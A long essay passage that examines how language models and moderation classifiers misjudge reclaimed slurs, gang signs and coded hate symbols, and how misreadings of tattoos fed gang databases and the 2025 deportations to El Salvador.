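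Rebecca Dorn and colleagues had found similar problems in 2024 using QueerReclaimLex, their dataset of LGBTQ slurs in reclaimed and other uses. According to Chance and colleagues' summary of that work, classifiers and language models disproportionately flagged gender-queer authors' own non-derogatory uses as harmful, even when the models had information about the author's identity. Telling a model who is speaking may therefore not be enough for it to judge well.

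Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, will end the service after 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and offers customers no direct help with moving to something else. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rerun the comparison with the annotators. Platforms that relied on Perspective will need a replacement, and language models are the obvious candidates.

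### An audit of the possible replacements

Chance and Chang's audit, which followed the IYKYK study later in 2026, tested Perspective and eight such candidates on the same 300 posts. Four of the eight were built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and AllenAI's WildGuard. The other four were related general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a chat model that the audit calls WildChat. Chance and Chang had expected the general-purpose models to do better because they thought training for moderation destroys nuance, but neither kind did consistently better.

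Chance and Chang based the answer key on the majority answer to the question about pride, insular or neither. They merged pride and insular into "reclaimed" and counted "neither" as "derogatory". About 59% of the posts were labeled reclaimed, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have the same accuracy. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that figure, and only when the prompt included definitions.

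They also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how much a system's labels agree with the annotators' majority beyond chance. Pooled across the three slurs, it ranged from -0.10 to 0.30. The systems did best on the b-word. On the n-word, every system was at or below chance except Llama 3, which reached 0.04.

WildGuard did worst, with 37% accuracy. It flagged as harmful every post that a majority of annotators considered reclaimed, and nearly every derogatory post.

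These results are weak evidence against the models because the answer key is unreliable. Annotators' agreement on the merged label behind the key was 0.21 at best and slightly below zero for the n-word. A majority vote produces a label even when annotators agree no better than chance, but that label may depend mostly on which six people took part. A seventh Black annotator might also have scored close to zero against it. We therefore can't tell from the models' near-zero kappa for the n-word whether they read the posts badly or there was no stable answer to find. The systems did best on the b-word, which is also where the annotators agreed most.

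Counting "neither" as "derogatory" makes the key worse. Annotators chose "neither" when the slur wasn't reclaimed, whether the word was used as abuse or just meant a cigarette or a dog. A system that correctly labelled the cigarette post as not derogatory would be marked wrong. The key can also count a derogatory post as harmless because the audit's two-way label can't record a use as both reclaimed and derogatory. Of the 600 n-word labels, 439 were "reclaimed" and 276 were "derogatory", so at least 115 must have been both. People can, for example, use a reclaimed word to be rude to a friend. The annotators also answered a separate yes-or-no question about derogation, and agreed on it somewhat more. Those answers would probably have made a better key for a moderation audit.

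The share of answers that were some kind of reclaimed use also differed by slur, at about 73% for the n-word and about 36% for the b-word. A system that calls most slurs derogatory will be less accurate on the n-word for that reason alone. The imbalance can't fully explain the accuracy gap, because kappa adjusts for it and gives the same order, but it is a reason not to read the accuracy figures as a direct measure of bias against Black users.

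Some of the systems were also tested on a kind of text they weren't built for. AllenAI built WildGuard for chatbot conversations, not tweets. Chance and Chang acknowledge this but say that platforms increasingly reuse moderation systems outside their intended setting. That seems a fair warning to platforms, but not a fair criticism of WildGuard.

Chance and Chang describe Omni-Moderation as a service that returns probability scores for categories such as hate and harassment, yet they report that it also produced written labels and explanations. They attribute these to an "integrated configuration" without saying what that is. GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, which they describe as built on the same base model, behaved much alike in these written tasks, so perhaps a chat model wrote the answers attributed to Omni-Moderation. Until someone clears this up, its written labels are weak evidence about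 the service that platforms actually use.

The probability scores don't have this problem, but they still look poor. Omni-Moderation often gave high hate or harassment scores to posts that annotators considered reclaimed, while many derogatory b-word posts got hate scores near zero. Llama Guard 3 similarly flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, nearly always under its hate category. That category covers content that demeans or dehumanizes people because of characteristics such as race, which a friendly use of the n-word doesn't do.

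WildGuard flagged almost all 300 posts, so no correction to the answer key would make it good at telling them apart. A platform that used it on posts containing these slurs would in practice be filtering by word.

### What adding definitions to the prompt changed

A natural remedy is to tell the model what reclamation is. Chance and Chang tried this with GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat. In the basic prompt, the model was a content moderation assistant that had to label the slur as reclaimed or derogatory, name the context and give a brief reason. The longer prompt defined a slur as reclaimed when people in the community used it to show pride, camaraderie or a shared identity, and as derogatory when it expressed a low opinion of someone. It also included a note that members can be derogatory toward each other and definitions of the eight possible contexts.

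Labels moved toward the annotators' majority for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, and away from it for Llama 3 and WildChat. For every slur, Gemma 2 corrected more labels than it spoiled. WildChat's accuracy at naming the contexts fell from 28% to 5%, worse than picking one of the eight at random, because it began to use the same three for nearly everything.

But besides adding definitions, the longer prompt told the model to act as an expert in sociolinguistics and to assume that the author belonged to the community. The annotators had been asked to make the same assumption, but the basic prompt left it out, so models given that prompt were answering a different question from the annotators. Some of the improvement may have come from removing this mismatch. Isolating the effect of the definitions would require adding them and the assumption separately.

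Copying the longer prompt into a real moderation system would be unwise because telling a model to assume that every author is in-group would let anyone use the n-word as though they were Black. The annotators wanted more than twice as many of those posts reported if the author was an outsider.

The definitions changed the models' explanations more consistently than their verdicts. With the basic prompt, when models judged a use to be reclaimed, they tended to mention affection and playfulness for the b-word, and agency and counter-speech for the n-word. With the longer prompt, they tended to use "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride" instead for all three slurs. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of *derogatory* verdicts on the n-word.

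Chance and Chang take this as a sign that the models were repeating the definitions rather than using them to tell the two cases apart. That may be too harsh, because their method counts words and ignores negation, as they acknowledge. Many of the explanations could reasonably have described a use as "not reclamatory". The more practical worry is that a moderator who reads such an explanation learns more about the rule than about what in the post led to the verdict.

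ShieldGemma can't write explanations, so Chance and Chang tested it with the change described earlier, adding a sentence to its hate-speech policy that exempts reclaimed language. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a system finds reclaimed posts without wrongly including others, rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

That improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that answered "reclaimed" every time would have an F1 of about 0.74. It would find all the reclaimed posts, and 59% of its answers would be right. F1 on this set of posts therefore rewards any change that makes a system more lenient. The exemption also lowered ShieldGemma's violation scores for derogatory posts, on average by about half as much as for reclaimed ones. For the n-word, the two falls were almost equal, at 0.13 and 0.15. For the b-word, the exemption lowered the scores of derogatory posts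 by 0.05 and of reclaimed posts by only 0.02, the opposite of the intended effect.

Chance and Chang conclude that the sentence made ShieldGemma less sensitive overall without making it better at telling the two uses apart. They are right about the n-word and the b-word. But the overall averages are hard to explain unless f-word scores fell much more for reclaimed posts than for derogatory ones, so the sentence probably helped with that slur. A platform considering such an exemption should check each slur separately and count the abusive posts the exemption lets through as well as the friendly ones it saves.

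### Evidence from other languages

Agreement about reclaimed slurs isn't always low. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect reclaimed LGBTQ terms in 4,983 social media posts in Italian, Spanish and English. Five people judged each post, drawn from 165 native speakers in groups balanced by gender and LGBTQ+ identity. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.60 in Italian, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.16 in English.

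The Italian figure is far higher than anything in the IYKYK study. The Italian posts may have been clearer, because the organisers searched for slurs alongside words such as "pride" and "rainbow". One example would be hard to read as an attack, because the writer calls herself disabled and a lesbian, using an Italian slur for "lesbian", and writes about what Pride month means to her.

The English labels look less reliable. In one post, the writer says they use the t-word only when working on their cars, where it is short for "transmission", and that trans people are too fabulous to abbreviate. The majority label is "reclaimed", though the writer isn't reclaiming the slur. The post is friendly, and annotators may have chosen that label because they had no better one.

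*I2C At MultiPRIDE* (Vázquez-Ramos, Mata-Vázquez and Pachón-Álvarez, 2026) trained a classifier on all three languages. The average of its F1 scores on reclaimed and non-reclaimed posts was 0.84 in Italian, 0.71 in Spanish and 0.57 in English, the same order as the annotators' agreement. On reclaimed English posts alone, its F1 was 0.21, and nearly four in five of the English posts it labelled as reclaimed were not. Annotator disagreement may partly explain the weaker English results, but so may a shortage of examples, since the English training data had 88 reclaimed posts and the Italian data had 207.

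The competition's Italian and Spanish posts came with their authors' profile descriptions, so entrants could also test whether guessing who is speaking helps. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 read each post and profile and label the author as LGBTQ-affiliated or not. They trained one model on those labels and combined it with a second model that detected reclaimed slurs. The combination scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, while an ordinary classifier given the same posts and profiles scored 0.90 and 0.67. The differences were not statistically significant, so the extra step brought no measurable benefit.

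Both systems could read the profiles, so this result shows only that turning a profile into an explicit guess about sexuality added nothing here, not that profiles are useless. One possible reason is that most posts by authors labelled as affiliated weren't reclaimed. DeepSeek labelled 430 Italian posts as having affiliated authors, but only 207 Italian posts were reclaimed. Even if all 207 came from affiliated authors, more than half of that group's posts weren't reclaimed. In Spanish, the figure is at least 63%. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks to privacy and the danger of stereotyping, and say they used the labels only to train the model, not to identify anyone. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities at all, because it supports surveillance.

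### Would newer models do better?

All these tests used models much weaker than the best ones available now. The general-purpose models in Chance and Chang's audit date from 2024 or earlier, and three of the four are small. Most teams in the Italian competition fine-tuned small models, and one of the generative models that performed badly in Vázquez-Ramos and colleagues' tests had only half a billion parameters. No one seems to have published a test of 2026's strongest models on reclaimed slurs.

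Such models would probably avoid some of the mistakes. A larger model would likely recognise a Noname lyric or British slang for a cigarette, and a model that can read the whole thread should have less trouble with a joke between friends. But even a stronger model can't determine from one line of text whether a stranger is Black. Nor can it satisfy both the gay man who uses the f-word with affection and the trans person who regards it as someone else's word. A platform has to decide whose reading of such posts should count before anyone can say whether the model judged them correctly.

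## What can gang colours and signs prove?

People usually want a gang sign to tell them something about a person, such as whether he belongs to a gang, whereas a judge assessing a swastika or a slur mostly has to work out what the post means. A picture can rarely prove gang membership, because members' relatives and neighbours, fans of the same rapper and supporters of the same team use the same colours, hand signs, tattoos and emojis. A sign that everyone recognises on one street may also mean nothing a few miles away, or a year later.

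A wrong reading can also have far worse consequences than a deleted post. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) mention a New York case in which misread gestures on Facebook led to the arrest of more than 100 young Black men, some of whom had nothing to do with the crime.

### What Chicago residents saw that outsiders missed

Desmond Patton, a social work researcher, has spent years studying how gang violence and social media reinforce each other in Chicago. The work began with the tweets of Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old self-described gang member who died in 2014. For *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (2016), two young Chicagoans working as research assistants translated the tweets and explained new terms before social workers analysed the posts.

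The 2019 study tested how much this local knowledge matters. Patton and colleagues hired two Black Chicagoans through a violence prevention organisation to label 1,851 tweets that contained images. The two, a man in his early twenties and an outreach worker in her late twenties, knew the local language and gang activity. The researchers didn't tell them how to define aggression, because they wanted to learn the residents' own definition. Two social work students labelled the same tweets after a long training that included a week of observing users from the dataset.

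Residents marked 23.6% of the tweets as aggressive and students marked 6.7%, counting any tweet that at least one member of the group marked. When only one group saw aggression, it was the residents about 95% of the time. Hand gestures explained much of the gap. The groups disagreed on 19% of all tweets but on about 42% of those that showed a hand gesture. The residents could tell "throwing up" a gang's sign, which claims a tie to the gang, from "throwing down" the sign, which insults it. Nothing in the students' labels suggested that gestures mattered, so hiring more students would not have exposed the problem.

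Local knowledge could also make a picture look less threatening. For example, the residents considered raised middle fingers neutral, while the students saw disrespect. The residents also recognised a handmade card as one sent from prison, and labelled that post as loss.

The residents were not necessarily right about every tweet. There were only two of them, one marked 50% more tweets than the other, and nobody checked either group's labels against later violence. Patton and colleagues suggest that the residents may have flagged more because a missed threat could get someone they know killed, whereas the students may have been trying not to stereotype young Black people. If so, some of the gap reflects how each group weighed missing a threat against flagging a harmless tweet.

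### What the classifiers could do

In *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on these tweets to detect aggression, loss and substance use. Violence outreach workers had asked for a tool to help them decide which posts to read first. The researchers therefore counted a tweet as aggressive if even one annotator had marked it, which gave 457 tweets instead of the 185 that a majority had marked. That threshold is sensible for deciding whom outreach workers should visit, but bad for deciding whom the police should visit.

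The classifiers' scores measure how well they ranked relevant tweets above others, where 1 is perfect. Using text and images together, they averaged 0.60, compared with 0.23 for random guessing. They did best on loss, at 0.82, and reached only about 0.55 on aggression. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018) improved on earlier text classifiers by adding context and vocabulary drawn from about a million unlabelled posts.

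The software was poor at detecting the signs. On the Twitter images, it scored 0.28 for hand gestures and 0.08 for tattoos. It scored 0.84 for tattoos in pictures from Tumblr, where the tattoo was usually the main subject. But better detection would not have made tattoos useful. When the researchers gave a classifier objects that people had marked by hand, removing the hand gestures lowered its score for detecting aggression by 0.09, while removing the tattoos made no difference.

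The text classifier also shows how quickly such clues expire. Its five strongest signs of aggression were the middle-finger and syringe emojis and the words "opps", "pipe" and "2017". The team had collected the tweets in February 2017, and the year is unlikely to have signalled aggression for long.

These results are old. A current vision-language model would surely find a tattoo more reliably, but there seems to be no published test of how well the strongest models interpret gang signs. The nearest evidence is the gesture study by Yerukola and colleagues, in which GPT-4o labelled most harmless gestures offensive. The Chicago classifiers were also not designed to detect gang membership. Everyone in the dataset had already suggested a gang connection on Twitter, so the study can't show whether software could tell members from their neighbours.

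### A drill song and a police request

The outreach workers described a real need. Chicago had more than 4,000 shooting victims in 2016, and grief expressed online can turn into plans for revenge. London's Metropolitan Police had a similar fear about drill, a style of rap whose lyrics often refer to local rivalries.

In January 2022 an Instagram account that promotes British music posted a clip of "Secrets Not Safe" by the rapper Chinx (OS). The police asked Meta to review every post containing the track, arguing that its reference to a 2017 shooting was a veiled threat and could provoke retaliation. Meta's staff removed 52 posts and its automated systems made another 112 removals, according to a Guardian report summarised in Melon Farmers' *Facebook's Oversight Board overturns UK police instigated ban on drill music video* (2022). People at the police and at Meta interpreted the song, and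 software applied their decision more widely.

The Board overturned the removal in *UK Drill Music* (2022). City AM's *Meta's independent board overturns police requested music video ban* reported that the Board called the police's concern an "understandable anxiety" given London's gun and knife violence. But the Board found too little evidence of a credible threat, and worried that Meta's relationship with the police could amplify bias.

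Police requests about drill music between June 2021 and May 2022 led to 879 removals, according to the Oversight Board's corrected figures. Only 28 of the requests concerned Meta's platforms, and they led to 24 removals. The song "Secrets Not Safe" alone led to 164 removals, so the police figures probably leave out most of the copies that software found.

A police officer may well know about a feud that no moderator could infer from a lyric. In that case the feud is the evidence of a threat, and Meta should ask the police for proof of it, because otherwise Meta is only checking whether the police are worried.

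### What reviews found in gang databases

Signs do more lasting damage when they help get someone listed in a gang database. Boston's points system, which gives four points for a bandana, is one example. CalGang, a database that California's police forces share, let officers list people partly for their tattoos, hand signs and dress. In 2016, the California State Auditor found 42 people in CalGang who, according to their records, were less than a year old when police entered them. Of those records, 28 gave an admission of gang membership as a reason for the entry. Police also lacked adequate support for 23% of the criteria that the auditor checked.

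In 2018, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, found that the London Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix didn't clearly distinguish offenders from victims of gang crime. The police dropped the Matrix in 2024.

Police officers, not AI judges, chose whom to put on these lists. Neither review measured how often a tattoo or a colour misled officers, but both found records too unreliable for training a model to recognise gang members. A model trained on those records would learn whom the police had listed, including babies and victims.

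### Tattoos and the deportations to El Salvador

In March 2025 the US government flew 238 Venezuelans to a maximum-security prison in El Salvador and accused them of belonging to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. It removed 137 of them under the Alien Enemies Act, an 18th-century wartime law, and the other 101 under ordinary immigration procedures, according to Michigan Public (2025).

To remove someone under the Act, officers had to complete a points form attached to the Department of Justice's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025). The table lists some of the form's 20 items.

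| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| Admitting membership to an officer, even unwittingly | 10 |
| Phone calls about gang business with known members | 10 |
| Taking part in crimes with other members | 6 |
| Police or intelligence reports that identify the person as a member | 4 |
| Tattoos "denoting membership/loyalty" to the gang | 4 |
| Insignia, logos, drawings or dress known to show allegiance | 4 |
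| Using the gang's hand signs | 2 |
| Appearing in group photos with two or more known members | 2 |
| Living with known members | 2 |

Eight points made someone a "validated" member, and six or seven could be enough after consultation with a supervisor and government lawyers. A supervisor had to approve every case. An officer adds up the points, and neither the guidance nor the form mentions AI.

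A tattoo and a piece of clothing together score eight points on the form. Because both are symbols, the officer would have to consult a supervisor and the lawyers before validating the person, but wouldn't need further evidence. A tattoo and a police report also score eight, but don't require that consultation. If whoever wrote the report had relied on the same tattoo, the form would count the tattoo twice. The form has no negative scores, so an innocent explanation can't lower the total, although a supervisor may consider one.

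It is harder to decide which tattoos denote membership. A 2023 Border Patrol sheet, filed in court with the *Declaration of Oscar Sarabia Roman* (2025), listed trains, stars on the shoulders, an AK-47, and a gas mask with "Real Hasta la Muerte", which is also the title of an album by the Puerto Rican rapper Anuel AA. The sheet added that roses, clocks and Chicago Bulls clothing were typical of Venezuelan culture and not definite signs of membership. Yet The Washington Times (2025) reported that border officials cited one man's rose, clock and crown tattoos as "well-known" gang signs. According to The Independent, clothing with Michael Jordan logos could count as gang dress.

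Five gang experts told CBS that Tren de Aragua doesn't use tattoos to signal membership, unlike MS-13 and some other Central American gangs (*Men detained in El Salvador's notorious prison detail harrowing experiences*). If they are right, a rose or a crown is about as common among ordinary tattooed Venezuelans as among the gang's members, and should earn no points. An "MS" tattoo on a Salvadoran man could still be strong evidence, so judges have to assess tattoos separately for each gang.

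### The disputed cases and the government's defence

Andry Hernandez Romero, a gay makeup artist seeking asylum, had "mom" and "dad" tattooed on his wrists with a crown above each. Reason's *The Trump Administration Is Using Tattoos, Logos, and Clothes* quotes immigration officials as writing that the crown "has been found to be an identifier" for the gang. Axios' *Most migrants sent to mega-prison have no apparent criminal record* (2025) reports that the crowns were the only evidence of membership that officials presented in court.

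Reporters examined every case and found that at least 163 of the more than 230 men had tattoos (The Texas Tribune, 2025). One was Albert Jesús Rodríguez Parra, who had worked at a Chicago baseball stadium. At his bond hearing, a government lawyer asked about his tattoos and a TikTok video in which he danced to a clip of someone shouting that Tren de Aragua was going to get you. Nearly 60,000 users had shared that clip, and Venezuelans used it to mock the idea that they were all gangsters. The judge denied bond because of a shoplifting conviction, not the video. The government deported him five days before his final asylum hearing.

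Officials detained José Manuel Ramos Bastidas when he came to his border appointment, so he had never been free in the United States. The Department of Homeland Security said that a law enforcement database had flagged him as a gang member. His lawyers blamed the match on his tattoos and an unsubstantiated report from Panama, and Panama's security ministry could find no documents about him. If his lawyers are right, his case shows how a database match can be mistaken for separate confirmation.

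The government's fullest defence is the *Declaration of Robert L. Cerna* (2025), a sworn statement by a senior immigration official. Cerna said that experienced officers had carefully vetted each man using evidence such as court records, surveillance, victims' statements and admissions, and "did not simply rely on" social media posts, hand gestures or "tattoos alone". He listed men with serious records or allegations, including one whom Chile wanted for a kidnapping involving the gang. The Texas Tribune and its partners confirmed that another deportee had a murder conviction in Venezuela.

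Some of this is much better evidence than a tattoo, but it concerns particular men and has no bearing on Hernandez Romero. Tattoos could also have been decisive even if they weren't the only evidence. A man with exactly eight points, four of them for a tattoo, would fall well below the threshold without it. According to CBS, Human Rights Watch found that only eight of the 252 Venezuelans sent to the prison had a conviction for a violent or potentially violent offence. That doesn't prove that the others weren't members, since people can join a gang without having a conviction.

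Cerna's argument about missing evidence is weaker. He acknowledged that many of the men had no US criminal record and explained that they hadn't been in the country long. That is a fair reason not to treat a clean record as proof of innocence. But he also argued that the lack of specific information about each man "actually highlights the risk they pose". If a criminal record and a lack of information both count against someone, no result of a background check can help him.

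The men also had no chance to contest the evidence before the United States deported them. In July 2025 El Salvador released them to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange. In February 2026 a judge ordered the US government to arrange for some of them to return, and an appeals panel appeared divided over that order in September (Associated Press' *Appeals court appears divided in case over Venezuelan migrants deported to* (2026)).

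### What a model can tell the person asking

A model shown Hernandez Romero's wrist tattoos could usefully report that US officials have treated crowns as a Tren de Aragua sign, that gang experts dispute this, and that a crown over "mom" most likely honours his mother. It shouldn't estimate the chance that he is a member. That estimate requires figures for how common the tattoo is among members and non-members, and how common membership is among people like him, and nobody has published reliable figures for any of these.

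A parent who finds a photo of their son making a hand sign probably cares most about whether he is safe. He could be in danger even if he isn't in a gang, because a rival gang, like the police, can misread the gesture. The model can explain what the sign may mean locally, note that its information may be out of date, and suggest asking him where he learned it. It should treat threats, weapons or a sudden fear of a particular place as more urgent than the sign, and a local outreach worker may be able to help. A teacher can also start by asking the pupil where he learned the sign. Reporting him to the police as a suspected gang member could create a record that remains after the sign has gone out of fashion.

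A moderator usually needs to decide whether a post threatens someone or breaks another rule, not who is in a gang. A "thrown down" sign next to a rival's name and a gun may be good evidence of a threat. The model should say which details support that reading, and send the post to someone who knows the area if the case depends on what the gesture means.

A police officer's question needs the most caution, because the answer may end up in a database or a deportation file. The model can identify a possible gang sign and list other explanations for it, but to conclude that someone is a member, it needs evidence that doesn't depend on the sign, such as a reliable admission, messages about gang business or crimes committed with known members. If the officer supplies a report that calls the person a member, the model should request the basis for that claim. The police can, however, act at once on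 a specific threat to shoot someone, whether or not the person who made it belongs to a gang.

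## How should a model read codes chosen to look innocent?

Someone who posts a coded hate symbol wants only some people to recognise it, unlike gang members, who usually want others to recognise their signs. The symbol looks like an ordinary number, phrase, gesture or emoji, and only people who know the code understand its hateful meaning.

### One message, two audiences

Researchers call a coded word or phrase a dog whistle. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea with a 2019 speech in which the US senator Josh Hawley attacked a "cosmopolitan elite". Many listeners would have heard a complaint about worldly, well-travelled people. Others heard an attack on Jews, because antisemites use "cosmopolitan" to mean "Jewish". Hawley never mentioned Jews, so he could deny the second meaning. An AI judge, like a human listener, can't tell from the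 word alone which meaning he intended. A denial wouldn't settle the question either, because someone who didn't know the code would deny it in the same words.

Some codes only show the speaker's allegiance, while others also convey something about a target. A neo-Nazi who puts 88 in a username signals allegiance, but an antisemite who puts triple parentheses around a name also marks that person as Jewish. Both codes, like the monkey emoji, have many ordinary uses.

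| Code | Hateful use | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | "Heil Hitler" | The keys on a piano, a birth year, good luck or "bye-bye" in Chinese |
| Triple parentheses | Marking a named person as Jewish | Computer code, formulas, online hugs, Jewish users defiantly marking their own names |
| Monkey emoji | Comparing a Black person to an ape | Videos of monkeys, memes, pranks |

Nobody seems to have counted the uses of 88 or triple parentheses, but the ordinary uses must outnumber the hateful ones many times over. Programmers, for example, routinely type nested parentheses. But the proportions can reverse in a narrower setting. Triple parentheses around a banker's surname in a political rant are probably antisemitic.

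### How codes age

A code begins when someone gives an ordinary expression a second meaning. The link between the two may be a stereotype or a similar sound, or it may be arbitrary, as when white supremacists on 4chan invented a set of innocent-looking substitutes for slurs. Other members of the community learn the code by seeing it used. Eventually journalists, researchers and moderators learn it too, and its users may move on to another. The "OK" sign instead started as a hoax about a code that didn't exist.

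A code can stop working once people expose its meaning. A television advertisement supporting George Bush's 1988 presidential campaign featured Willie Horton, a Black man who had committed a rape while on leave from a prison sentence for murder. Without mentioning race, it appealed to white voters' fears until critics publicly called it racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues tracked Horton's name in speeches to the US Congress. In 1988 the politicians who mentioned him were extremely conservative on average, but the average soon became much more liberal, presumably because critics were now citing the advertisement as an example of racism. A filter that still treated "Willie Horton" as a racist code would mostly have flagged those critics.

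But 88 stayed in use after its meaning was exposed. Neo-Nazis can still use it to find each other, and many people still don't know what it means. Lists of codes therefore need regular checks, because an entry's age doesn't show whether anyone still uses the code. If extremists drop a code but it stays on the list, the entry flags only innocent people. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) makes the same point about word lists in general, which miss new slurs and wrongly flag harmless language as they get older.

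Words can also gain a hateful meaning without losing the old one. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) identifies 19 such words, including "snowflake", "curry", "swine" and "karen", from more than 20,000 entries in existing lists. It compares American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 with online posts from 2001 to 2024, most of them from extremist forums. Its word counts don't separate the meanings, so they don't show how often "curry" is a slur and how often it refers to food.

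The researchers also needed to know when each word became hateful, so they asked two Gemini 3 models to judge words as an early 20th-century linguist and then as a modern one, and looked for words that changed category. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of the words they picked, and runs of different models shared about 5%. Asking a model once is too unreliable, so the researchers had to combine ten runs of each model and check the results by hand.

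Training data also goes out of date, although it is hard to measure how much this matters. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and found that most were worse at detecting hateful posts from later in that period. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect. The paper suggests that models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" as ham, and miss newer ones, such as "gammon" as a British political insult.

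Most of GPT-4o's fall probably reflects a dip in the share of hateful posts between the two samples. One weak model in the test apparently labeled every post harmless, so its scores depend only on the mix of posts. Those scores imply that about half of the 2017 sample was hateful, but only about 30% of the 2022 sample. F1 on hateful posts drops when those posts become rarer, even if the model's error rates stay the same. With unchanged error rates, GPT-4o's score would still have fallen to about 0.64.

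A second experiment avoids this problem. Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined synonym. GPT-4o changed its verdict on about 9% of the sentences, and six of the 20 models tested did so on more than 10%. Models that did well on standard hate-speech tests weren't reliably better at handling the new words.

### What language models recognise

In 2023, Mendelsohn and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning of a dog whistle in only 8.5% of its answers when the prompt offered no help, and in 54% when the prompt defined dog whistles and hinted at a secret meaning. They also found that Perspective API rated hateful messages as far less toxic when a code such as "cosmopolitan" replaced the name of the targeted group.

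de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK* (not the similarly titled study of reclaimed slurs), tested newer models on the language of two forums. One was Stormfront, which is white supremacist, and the other was Incels, which is misogynistic. The best model, Llama 3.3, scored 64 out of 100 on F1 at deciding whether a Stormfront word was in-group language, and 80 for Incels words. Incels words were easier partly because members keep reusing the same word parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx".

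Example posts helped a lot when the task was to explain a word. With ten posts, Llama correctly defined 90% of the Incels terms, compared with 45% when it received only the word and a definition of in-group language. It reached 74% on Stormfront, which uses more acronyms and symbols. But when models had to decide whether a word was in-group language, most of them found more of the real terms with example posts and also mislabeled more ordinary words. The researchers suspect this happened because the prompt said the posts came from the forum. A moderation model could make the same mistake if its prompt says a post comes from a suspicious account.

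Even extremists use words in their ordinary sense. "Apache" can refer to a transphobic meme, but all ten example posts the researchers supplied were about real helicopters. In-group language isn't always hateful either. An Incels member who writes "looksmaxx" may only be recommending exercise.

Finding codes that nobody has listed yet is even harder. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, gave systems a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and asked them to find the rest. Earlier methods mostly scored below 5 out of 100. A system that first looked for similar posts and then used a language model or a keyword extractor to pick out the codes did 2 to 20 points better. These scores may be too low, because the test counts a code as correct only if it is already in a reference list, so a system that found a new dog whistle would lose points.

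Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, gave three language models a description of the ways people disguise meanings, without reference to any particular code. On 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, the models did better with this description than with any of four existing classifications or with none. This approach is sensible because methods of making codes probably change more slowly than the codes themselves. But recognising that a post is coded doesn't show that it is hateful. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) describes a system that correctly linked "crime rate" to racist dog whistles, yet missed an allusion to the persecution of a minority because the text contained cheerful words such as "enjoy".

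Another option is to let the model search the web. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) does this for new Chinese expressions. Its prompt for collecting candidates instructs the model to extract suspicious terms even when it isn't certain they are toxic. That is reasonable for making a list of terms to investigate, but a platform that removed posts on the same basis would delete a lot of harmless slang. One of the prompt's examples is "river crab", a pun that Chinese internet users make about censorship. People who disguise their words may be avoiding a censor rather than attacking anyone. Search results can also mislead, since people write web pages about the Nazi meaning of 88 but rarely about its use as a birth year. Hoaxers like those behind the "OK" hoax could also plant false pages for the model to find.

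### Hate hidden inside pictures

An image generator can arrange the details of an ordinary scene so that a word or symbol appears when the viewer steps back. *Hate in Plain Sight* presents 1,860 such pictures, made from 62 hateful words and symbols. Human annotators could find the hidden message in 1,571 of them, though for 540 of those they needed help, such as a blurred or smaller copy.

Six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models then judged the 1,571 pictures. The researchers also made pictures with hidden digits from 0 to 9 to measure false alarms. The table shows four of the 15 systems. For each vision-language model, it gives the results from the better of two prompting methods.

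| System | Hidden hateful words flagged | Hidden hate symbols flagged | Hidden digits wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 (classifier) | 20.9% | 24.5% | 17% |
| LLaVA-Next | 10.2% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Gemini 2 | 3.0% | 4.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3% |

Every system missed at least three-quarters of the hateful pictures, including the best classifier, Q16, and the best language model, LLaVA-Next. Of the 14 systems with a reported false alarm rate, 11 wrongly flagged 3% or fewer of the digits. The researchers take this as a sign that the systems are generally reliable on safe pictures, but a system that flags almost nothing will raise few false alarms even if it can't tell hateful pictures from safe ones. The two best detectors were also among the three systems with the most false alarms. LLaVA-Next flagged hateful pictures about as often as digits, although its false alarm figure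 may come from a different prompt.

GPT-4o flagged all of the hateful words and symbols when they appeared openly, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers had used GPT-4o to choose the set, discarding any word or symbol it didn't classify as hateful. The perfect score makes its failure on the hidden ones look especially dramatic.

The safe pictures also don't test whether a model recognizes innocent uses of hate symbols. None of them hides a Hindu swastika, a Japanese temple sign or a crossed-out Nazi emblem, and a single digit can't test how a model reads 88. A model that condemned every hidden swastika could therefore have the same near-zero false alarm rate as one that distinguished hateful uses from innocent ones.

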